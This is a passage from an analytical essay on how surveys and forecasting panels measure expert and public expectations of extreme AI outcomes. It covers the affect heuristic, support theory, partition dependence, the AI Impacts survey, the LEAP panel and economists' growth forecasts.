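| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The affect heuristic predicts the first three results but not the last. Learning that a technology is less useful should have made people like it less and so think it riskier. The text persuaded them that the technology was less useful, but they didn't conclude that it was more dangerous. Two of the three low-benefit texts had already failed in this way in Oregon. Efendic and colleagues suggest that low benefits may not arouse much feeling, or that people know that useless things are seldom very dangerous.

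The replication confirms that people connect their judgements of risk and benefit, but it doesn't show that feelings are the reason. Neither team tested whether the texts worked by changing how people felt about the technologies. People may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", or they may be reasoning sensibly. Someone who reads that nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years could well lower her rating of nuclear power's benefit to society if she takes "benefit" to mean what is left after subtracting the harms. The connection was somewhat stronger among people who said they were in a pleasant mood, which hints that feelings matter.

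These results are some evidence against the idea that frightening people about AI helps to sell it. After reading about a technology's dangers, people rated it about one point less useful. But the nuclear text described waste and reactor accidents, which don't make nuclear power sound more capable, so the experiments don't rule out that warnings about AI's power attract investors.

### How experts and the public rate AI

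Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked similar questions about AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract says 1,110) and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. The survey had 71 short scenarios of what AI might do or be in ten years, such as "destroys humanity" and "independently drives automobiles". Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether they would be good or bad overall.

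People who rated AI as riskier on average tended to rate it as less beneficial. The correlation was −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among the experts (95% confidence interval −0.45 to −0.12). Some of this correlation may be due to chance, since people who happened to be given several grim scenarios would probably have rated risk high and benefit low.

The correlation of −0.30 between the experts' ratings of risk and benefit is weak enough that many experts could rate both highly. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, about 20% of the experts were above the expert average on both, compared with 25% if the two ratings had been unrelated. The same calculation gives about 14% for the public. The experts' average ratings for risk and benefit were both above the midpoint of the scale, while the public rated AI as risky and slightly useless on average.

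On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts gave AI that "can optimize itself" an average of 58 for benefit and 30 for risk. The public gave it averages of 12 and 43. So the experts saw self-improving AI as much more useful than the public did, but they did not see it as safe.

There is also some evidence that belief in AI's power raises ratings of both risk and benefit. Members of the public who thought the scenarios more likely to happen tended to rate AI as riskier (a correlation of 0.21) and more beneficial (0.14), even though risk and benefit ratings were strongly negatively correlated. Among the experts, those who expected more from AI saw clearly more benefit in it (0.40). Their correlation with risk was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small group.

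None of these ratings measures the probability of an extreme outcome. The experts gave AI that "destroys humanity" an average risk rating of 31, far below the 74 they gave AI that "knows everything about me". Presumably they rated extinction lower because they thought it very unlikely, not because they thought it less bad than losing their privacy, so a risk rating combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. A person could also rate most uses of AI as fairly safe and still give extinction a 5% chance.

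Even so, people who simply like a technology should predict great benefits and dismiss the dangers, and people who dislike it should do the reverse. Enthusiasm alone is therefore a poor explanation of why someone would predict both extremes.

But this doesn't make a paired claim better evidence that a technology is powerful. In the earlier invented example, people made paired claims about 60% of powerful technologies and 15% of weak ones, for a likelihood ratio of 4. If the affect heuristic prevented half the claims about each group, the rates would be 30% and 7.5%, and the ratio would still be 4. The claims would be stronger evidence only if the heuristic prevented a larger share of those about weak technologies than of those about powerful ones, which none of these experiments tested.

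### How a description can make an outcome seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In their support theory, each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If *s*(*A*) is the support for one description and *s*(*B*) the support for its alternative, people judge the probability of *A* to be

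*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Breaking a description into parts usually brings more evidence to mind, which raises the description's total support. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others, who judged the parts separately, gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

Detailed descriptions could also inflate both extremes of a forecast about AI. Suppose a reader assigns one unit of support to an extremely good outcome, one to an extremely bad outcome and 18 to everything in between, which gives each extreme a probability of 5%. She then reads a detailed account of the cures AI might find and another of the disasters it might cause. If each account doubles the support for its outcome, her estimates rise to about 9% each, although she has learned nothing about whether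 either outcome is likely.

Amodei's two long essays might affect readers in this way, but the effect depends on which outcomes a writer describes. If the reader had instead read a detailed account of an ordinary future that doubled the support for the middle, her estimate for each extreme would have fallen to 2.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology is an account of that kind, so support theory gives readers a reason to be wary of both sides.

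Professional forecasters make a related mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations was. The second group gave a higher probability, although a suspension that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

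### How the list of options changes the answer

The number of options in a question can also affect the probability that people give to each one. Suppose someone asks whether next Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. A person who thinks of two possibilities, Sunday or not, may start near 50%, while one who thinks of seven days may start near 14%. Craig Fox and his colleagues called this partition dependence. They found that people tend to start with equal probabilities for the possibilities they have in mind, and then adjust too little for what they know.

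Partition dependence could make a forecaster who thinks both extremes very unlikely appear to take both seriously. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, so an equal share was 20%. If a researcher believed each extreme had a 1% chance, but her answers moved a quarter of the way towards 20%, she would write nearly 6% for each. She would then count among those who gave at least 5% to both.

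This effect can explain small probabilities better than large ones. If a researcher believed that one extreme had a 30% chance, the same drift would lower her answer to 27.5%. A survey could measure the effect by giving half of its respondents three options and the other half seven, then checking whether the second group assigned lower probabilities to the extremes.

Some people also have an extreme response style, meaning they habitually choose the ends of a rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, such a person might give AI a 6 for both risk and benefit, which would look like a paired claim, but she might rate bicycles the same way. If she had to divide 100% among several outcomes, choosing the ends of the scale would mean giving one outcome 100% and the rest 0%. This habit can therefore produce paired ratings much more easily than paired probabilities.

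Some evidence suggests that extreme response style, a general tendency to give extreme answers, does not explain high estimates of AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which specialists and skilled generalist forecasters predicted threats to humanity. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. If they tended to give extreme answers in general, they should have done so for both periods.

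### From 2% to one in 30 million

Karger's team also surveyed 912 college graduates from outside the tournament. Their median answers were a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The researchers then asked the same group again, in a different format. They listed about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and then asked for each extinction risk as "1 in X".

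The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The new question changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The examples clearly had some effect. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 podcast interview, Karger said that his team later removed the smallest probabilities from the list, and that several people then chose the lowest number left. They may have had no idea how likely extinction was, or they may have chosen that number to mean "as unlikely as possible".

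Percentages have the opposite problem, because people rarely use ones below 1%. Karger recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15%. Some people evidently use 15% to mean "probably not", although a risk analyst would treat a 15% chance of extinction as an emergency.

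A few careless respondents can't explain the public's median of 2%. If 95 people out of 100 believed the risk was 0.1% and the other five carelessly wrote 50%, the average would be 2.6% but the median would still be 0.1%. A large share of the group must therefore have been using small percentages loosely.

The lower estimate isn't necessarily better. It implies that extinction by AI is only a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president, and nobody understands AI well enough to be that confident. Ord and colleagues' correction shows that even a small chance of an error in the reasoning would far outweigh a probability that low.

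Examples can also push an estimate up. In the same interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which was much closer to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger doesn't know whether comparisons usually help, and extinction has no record of past cases to check them against.

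People handle larger probabilities better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) took hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to coarser values. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information. A skilled forecaster's distinction between 10% and 20% may therefore be meaningful, but that is no reason to think she can also tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

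It would be useful to know whether AI experts respond to wording as strongly as the public does. When Karger gave the interview, his team had not yet tried the new question on specialists or on superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. Wording should affect both groups less, because superforecasters often work with probabilities and many specialists had settled views on AI before anyone surveyed them. Training may not remove the effect entirely, though. In 1948 the psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta had people bid for stated chances of winning a prize, and both students and professors of mathematics and statistics paid too much for small chances.

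Even if the change in wording affected experts far less than the public, experts could still give very different answers to the two questions. If the new wording lowered their estimates by a factor of 600, one-thousandth of the factor for the public, an estimate of 5% would become 1 in 12,000. The new wording might also lower their estimates for extremely good outcomes, but Karger's survey covered only disasters.

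## Surveys of AI researchers

Finding out whether AI researchers take both extremes seriously requires asking many of them about both at once, in private. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has done this several times. Its latest published results are from October 2023. It ran the survey again in 2024 but apparently hasn't released the results.

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what speed of progress would make researchers most optimistic, 35% chose something slower than the current speed and 39% something faster. Researchers may have become more worried since then, although the two questions differ. Those who want to slow AI down may also still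 expect great benefits from it, so the newer result is only weak evidence about whether researchers predict both utopia and catastrophe.

### What AI Impacts asked

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of about 21,800 people, and 2,778 (15%) of those they could email replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Participants received $50 for a survey that typically took 16 minutes, and the researchers promised to anonymize the results.

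In one question, Grace and colleagues asked participants to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines able to outdo human workers at every task, will exist at some point. Participants divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The table shows the median answer for each option separately, so the rows don't add up to 100%. The last row comes from a 2019 survey in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues offered 524 researchers the same five options.

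| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia, 2023 | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Industry, 2023 | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |

The worst option in this question is more extreme than the best. Human extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, but "rapid growth in human flourishing" is well short of utopia, and much of the world has arguably had it since 1950. A researcher who gave 10% to the best option and 5% to the worst may have seen some chance of catastrophe and some chance of something like a very good century, rather than utopia.

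To answer the question, respondents must also assume that the machines are extraordinarily capable. A researcher who thought HLMI was a thousand years away could still answer it, and might well assign some probability to both extremes. So the answers are evidence of what researchers think such machines would do, but very little evidence of whether anyone will build them.

### Most of the worried researchers are hopeful

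Among all participants, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of these people (57%, or a third of all participants) were nevertheless hopeful on balance.

Some other surveys can't detect this combination because of how their questions are designed. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors in which 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. Each professor had to choose one point on a single scale, so the answers wouldn't distinguish hopeful professors who also feared extinction from those who didn't.

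Participants needed to give only 1% to each extreme to be among the 64% who gave some probability to both. Katja Grace, who has led every wave of the survey, says that many answers of 0% and 1% would probably be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. Some of the 64% may therefore have meant "practically impossible" when they wrote 1%, and some people who wrote 0% may have accepted a one-in-a-million chance.

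A better measure would be the share of participants who gave at least 5% to both extremes, but the published percentages only put limits on it. The median for an extremely good outcome was 10%, so at least half of the participants gave it 10% or more. Since 58% gave 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome, between 8% and 58% must have given at least 5% to both. The true figure is probably well above the minimum. The anonymous answers are public, so anyone could calculate it.

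Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI considered both extremes somewhat more likely. Their median probability for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% among those who had thought little about it. On separate questions about extinction, the medians were 9% and 5%. This could be because closer study makes AI look more powerful, or because people who already expect enormous effects spend more time thinking about them.

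### What the format does to the numbers

The medians of 5% and 2% in the table are far from 20%, which is some evidence that partition dependence, the pull towards an equal 20% for each option, had a limited effect. A better test is to ask about extinction without the other options. The survey also did this, giving each participant one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

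| Cause in the question | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The mean for the first version was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 9% for an extremely bad outcome on the five-option question. Both formats could have raised people's estimates, even though the five-option mean was lower, if answers drift towards an equal split between the options. That split is 20% each for five options and 50% each for yes and no. A researcher who believes the risk is 5%, and whose answer drifts a quarter of the way towards an equal split, would write 8.75% with five options and 16.25% with two. These figures almost exactly match the survey means.

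Not everyone's answers drifted like this, because then nobody would have written less than 12.5% on the two-way question, and the median was 5%. More likely, a minority wrote something like 50% to mean "I have no idea". If 16% of the participants did this when they would otherwise have written 5%, the mean would rise by about 7 points and the median wouldn't change. So the median is a safer guide than the mean to what a typical researcher believes.

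Answers to the second version seem illogical, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more probable of the two, yet its median was twice as high. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them choose 10% or more. Here the share who did so rose only from 47% to 51%, and with groups of about 1,300 and 660 people, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

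Requiring the answers to add up to 100% causes a different problem, because any probability given to one extreme is unavailable for the other. If one researcher gives 10% to an extremely good outcome and another gives 50%, and each gives a tenth of the remainder to an extremely bad outcome, the first writes 9% for the bad outcome and the second writes 5%. The more hopeful researcher looks less worried, although both gave the bad outcome the same share of what was left.

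Because each person's answers to the five options must add up to 100%, the correlation between the extremes is pushed downwards. If answers to all five options varied equally and no pair was more closely related than any other, every pair would have a correlation of −0.25. That figure, not zero, is therefore the right baseline for a correlation calculated from the public data. Counting the people who gave at least 5% to each extreme mostly avoids the problem, since even someone who gives 90% to one has enough left for the other.

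Some critics suspect that people who write "5%" mean something far smaller, as members of the public seemed to in Karger's experiment. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that a person whose real estimate is one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%. She also asks what the many answers of 10% and 50% would mean if 5% meant almost nothing. Her reply is a reasonable defence of the median, but it can't show whether a researcher who writes 5% has good reason to prefer it to 2%.

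### The 85% who didn't answer

People who worry about AI may be more likely than others to answer a survey about its future. When people take part because the subject interests them, the effect can be very large. Before the discussion at a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

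An early survey shows the same problem on a smaller scale. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom put a similar five-part question to several groups in 2012 and 2013. The 170 people who replied gave, on average, about a one in three chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. That average depended heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom had invited. Respondents who had attended conferences on human-level AI gave 24% to an extremely bad outcome, while the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave it 8%.

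AI Impacts reduced selection bias by writing to every author it could find. Its invitation was vague, so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing and 95% of the rest reached the end, so few left after seeing the questions. Grace points out that even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried, the median estimate of the chance of extinction would still be 5%.

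Her best evidence concerns people with little interest in the subject. Only 10% of the participants said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about them, the median estimate for extinction or something similar was again 5%, which can't have been the work of committed campaigners.

Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. Women replied less often and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, so the survey may slightly exaggerate how common paired views are, though only about one researcher in ten was a woman. People in Asia also replied less often, and researchers who had studied there gave a higher median for extinction, 10%, so the lower response rate probably makes the results look too mild. Very senior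 researchers were about as worried as everyone else. Among those with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

None of this shows what the 85% who didn't reply believe. If the true share of researchers who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were 40% rather than 58%, the share among those who didn't reply would have to be about 37%. A gap that large seems unlikely after Grace's checks, but they don't rule it out. In 2024 she asked people who declined the survey why they had done so, and only 12 answered. Two said they wanted to prevent harm they expected such research to do.

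Missing answers matter much less if the question is only whether many experts hold both views, because more answers could not lower the number who do. About 1,700 published AI researchers gave some probability to both extremes, and about 900 were hopeful on balance but gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction.

A survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries seems to contradict even this. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation concluded that its survey "suggests not". But the centre had asked, "What worries you most about AI?", and a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily answer "misinformation", which is already happening. AI Impacts found much the same order of concerns when it asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years. The spread of false information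 came first, and 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The UCL survey therefore gives good reason not to describe AI researchers as preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is practically impossible. Its response rate, about 4% according to Grace, was also lower than that of the AI Impacts survey. In another survey, conducted in 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

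Respondents may also have had different catastrophes in mind. Grace acknowledges that "extremely bad" may cover many outcomes besides extinction, and that even the extinction questions include a permanent loss of human power. Some participants wrote in other disasters. A headline that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates what the survey found.

### Anonymous researchers have less to sell

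These answers are hard to explain as advertising. An anonymous survey reply can't attract an investor or impress a regulator. University researchers have no AI product to promote, and the share of people working in industry was only 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents.

In the survey, researchers in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and 5% on the extinction questions. If predictions of disaster came mainly from a wish to sell AI, industry researchers should be more willing than academics to make them. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good outcome, which might reflect enthusiasm for their employers' products but does not support the idea that companies are the source of the fear.

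Academics could still have absorbed the beliefs of companies, or of the newspapers that cover them. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI. If researchers' estimates had simply followed the public mood, they should have rated both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes as more likely. Instead, the average probabilities fell slightly. The average for an extremely bad outcome went from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, but researchers from the two original conferences answered much like the others.

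The median probability that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. In 2023, 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

So the researchers' paired estimates are probably sincere, but they may not be accurate. Participants expected machines to outperform people at all tasks about 70 years before they expected machines to be able to do all jobs. If these two achievements are nearly the same, as they seem to be, at least one of the forecasts must be badly wrong. Grace calls the estimates rough and thinks they are useful mainly because many people had assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried.

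The survey also lacks a comparison with other technologies. AI attracts people who think it will change the world, and battery research may attract people who think the same about batteries. Someone could ask battery researchers to assume that their field had achieved all its goals, and then give them the same five options. If they also gave 10% to an extremely good outcome and 5% to something like extinction, the AI researchers' answers would reflect the question, or researchers in general, more than AI. If they gave almost nothing to extinction, the AI researchers' answers would be much better evidence that AI is unusual.

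## Forecasts that depend on how far AI advances

Grace and colleagues asked researchers only about machines that can outdo people at everything, so their survey can't show whether the researchers would have hoped for less and feared less from weaker machines. Conditional forecasts are a way to find out. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) contrasts an ordinary forecasting question, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election, with a conditional one, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. A survey can ask the same people how likely a catastrophe is and what benefits they expect, first if AI improves slowly and then if it improves fast.

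If experts predict both extremes because AI is powerful, people who assume more capable AI should expect both more harm and more benefit. People who instead judge AI by how much they like it should raise one estimate and lower the other. People who merely expect more capable AI to bring better results on average should worry less about catastrophe.

Forecasts of what highly capable AI would do can't show whether AI will become that capable. A physicist who thinks cold fusion is impossible could still describe how cheap, limitless energy would change the world.

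### The same panel on harms and benefits

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, since June 2025. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, co-wrote the paper.

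Many of LEAP's questions depend on scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and unload the dishwasher in some homes. Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and finishes years of research in months or days. The scenarios cover what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

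The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about harms. An AI catastrophe here means one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the panel's forecasts of benefits from the next survey, which ended on 7 July.

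| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

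As the structural argument predicts, the panel expected both more danger and better health from more capable AI. Its experts didn't simply become gloomier about everything. Under rapid progress, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, the typical share was about 30%, which suggests a total of roughly 7%. Both totals leave around 5% for pandemics, wars and everything else, so nearly all the extra danger comes from AI. (This is a rough check, because medians don't divide exactly.)

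It is less clear that the extra danger comes from AI's power. The scenarios describe only 2030, while the forecasts run to 2100. In a spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, which LEAP defines as affordable AI that outperforms even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Many experts presumably expect such AI eventually, even if progress up to 2030 is slow. The 2% and 10% would then compare a late arrival with an early one, rather than weak AI with powerful AI. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said faster progress is riskier because governments and society would have less time to adapt.

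The forecasts for 2030 separate weak AI from powerful AI better, since in the slow scenario nobody would have very powerful machines by then. They differ by a factor of about 12. But Karger's experiment with the public showed that people are bad at choosing between tiny probabilities, so the 0.08% deserves little weight.

The political forecasts come closest to directly addressing the range of possible outcomes. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert forecast a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more democracies to become authoritarian argued that AI widens the range of political outcomes, adding more undemocratic possibilities than democratic ones.

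### How far this is from utopia

The panel forecast that American life expectancy would reach 95, 16 years above today's, but not until 2100. Amodei imagines that medical progress within a decade of powerful AI's arrival would let people live to about 150. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would soon do much about tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because people still die of these diseases mainly in places with poverty and inadequate health systems.

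If AI advanced rapidly, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Developing economies would grow by about 6%, roughly the same rate as in the 2000s. Some panellists thought that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty.

Experts also estimated how much money American chatbot users would need, on average, to give up AI. Their estimate for 2030 under rapid progress was about $18,000 a year, close to the $17,530 a year at which experiments in 2019 valued search engines. The methods differ, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, but experts who expected paradise by 2030 would probably have named a much larger sum.

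Forecasters expect life satisfaction to change little by 2040, however fast AI advances. In 2025, people around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, and none is above 6.1. Panellists noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely affected this rating, so the small forecast change may reflect the rating's stability more than AI's expected effect on people's lives.

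The experts may still see some chance of utopia despite these modest numbers, because LEAP asked about the two extremes differently. It asked for the probability of a disaster, but for benefits it mostly published the middle of each expert's range. Someone who gave a 10% chance to a world where nearly everyone is delighted with life could still give a median of 5.5. The exception is growth, where the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10% in 2050 under rapid progress. Growth of 10% is the bottom of the range that Amodei suggests, and the one-in-ten chance happens to match the panel's 10% for a catastrophe by 2100.

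### Where AI might rank among inventions

LEAP has also asked how large AI's effects will be, regardless of whether they are good or bad, which is close to what "power" means here. It used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks inventions by their impact on society. The table shows panellists' average probabilities for AI's rank in 2040, given in April and May 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

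| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower (technology of the decade, at most) | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 (technology of the century) | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (technology of the millennium) | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (technology of the epoch) | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts rated electricity's level of impact as the most likely for AI, which is also the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. But the experts also gave a 35% chance to something bigger, so a person can think AI will most probably resemble electricity and still take much larger effects seriously. The superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, although probably few of them entered their field because they believed in AI.

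The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individually, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The experts' combined probability for Levels 9 and 10 rose only three points from its 2025 value of 32%.

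Among LEAP's experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. About two thirds of both groups thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### What economists expect from very capable machines

The rapid scenario describes machines that surpass people at most kinds of work. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used much the same three scenarios to test whether people who accept this premise expect an economic revolution. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts were paid $100 an hour.

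With no scenario specified, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. Under a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median economist expected 3.5%, with a 10% chance of less than 1% and a 10% chance of more than 7%. People who work on AI expected 5.3%. An extra percentage point of growth each year would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050. But growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, and no group's forecast was near the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed.

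The economists explained that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and the car did, and that ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips would hold growth back. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the economists may also have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates because the survey prominently displayed charts of them. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished the survey.

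The economists' growth forecasts also became more spread out, mostly upwards. For average growth from 2025 to 2029, the standard deviation of their pooled forecasts was 1.5 percentage points with no scenario specified and 2.0 under rapid AI progress. If both sets of forecasts followed bell curves, the chance of growth above 7% would rise from 0.1% to 3.4% under rapid progress, while the chance that the economy shrinks would stay between 4% and 5%.

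About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. The median economist expected that share to fall to 58% by 2050 with no scenario specified, and to 55% under rapid AI progress. In the pooled forecasts, the chance that it would fall below 45% was about one in seven, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce. The economists thus expected AI to make the country richer but saw a real chance of social upheaval. They were predicting both benefit and harm, but on a much smaller scale than utopia or extinction.

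### Agreement about machines, disagreement about effects

People who expect different things from AI could disagree about what machines will be able to do, or about what effects those abilities will have. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagree mainly about the abilities. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' forecasts for 2030 growth into four parts and concluded that they disagree mainly about the effects.

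| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists' disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists' disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last share is tiny even though the economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a 20% chance or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7%. This made little difference to their growth forecasts because they didn't expect growth to differ much between scenarios. If growth is 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.4% otherwise, an economist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should forecast 2.58%, and one who gives it a 7% chance should forecast 2.46%. But their growth forecasts varied widely even when they all assumed rapid progress.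 A quarter expected 2.9% or less, and another quarter expected 4.5% or more.

Some of that disagreement may arise because people who read the same description can imagine different machines. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because most of those who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

If the economists are right, agreement about what AI can do doesn't settle how powerful it is, because power is the size of the change it causes. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that building an impressive machine is different from transforming society. It also weakens the structural argument's inference that more capable AI will have larger effects. The economists accepted that inference, but expected the effects to be only somewhat larger.

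Forecasters of catastrophe who started from the same premise have disagreed far more. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a project from April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

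Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the sceptics gave only a 0.12% chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by then, while the worried group gave 20%. Eight weeks of argument had changed these estimates little from the initial 0.10% and 25%.

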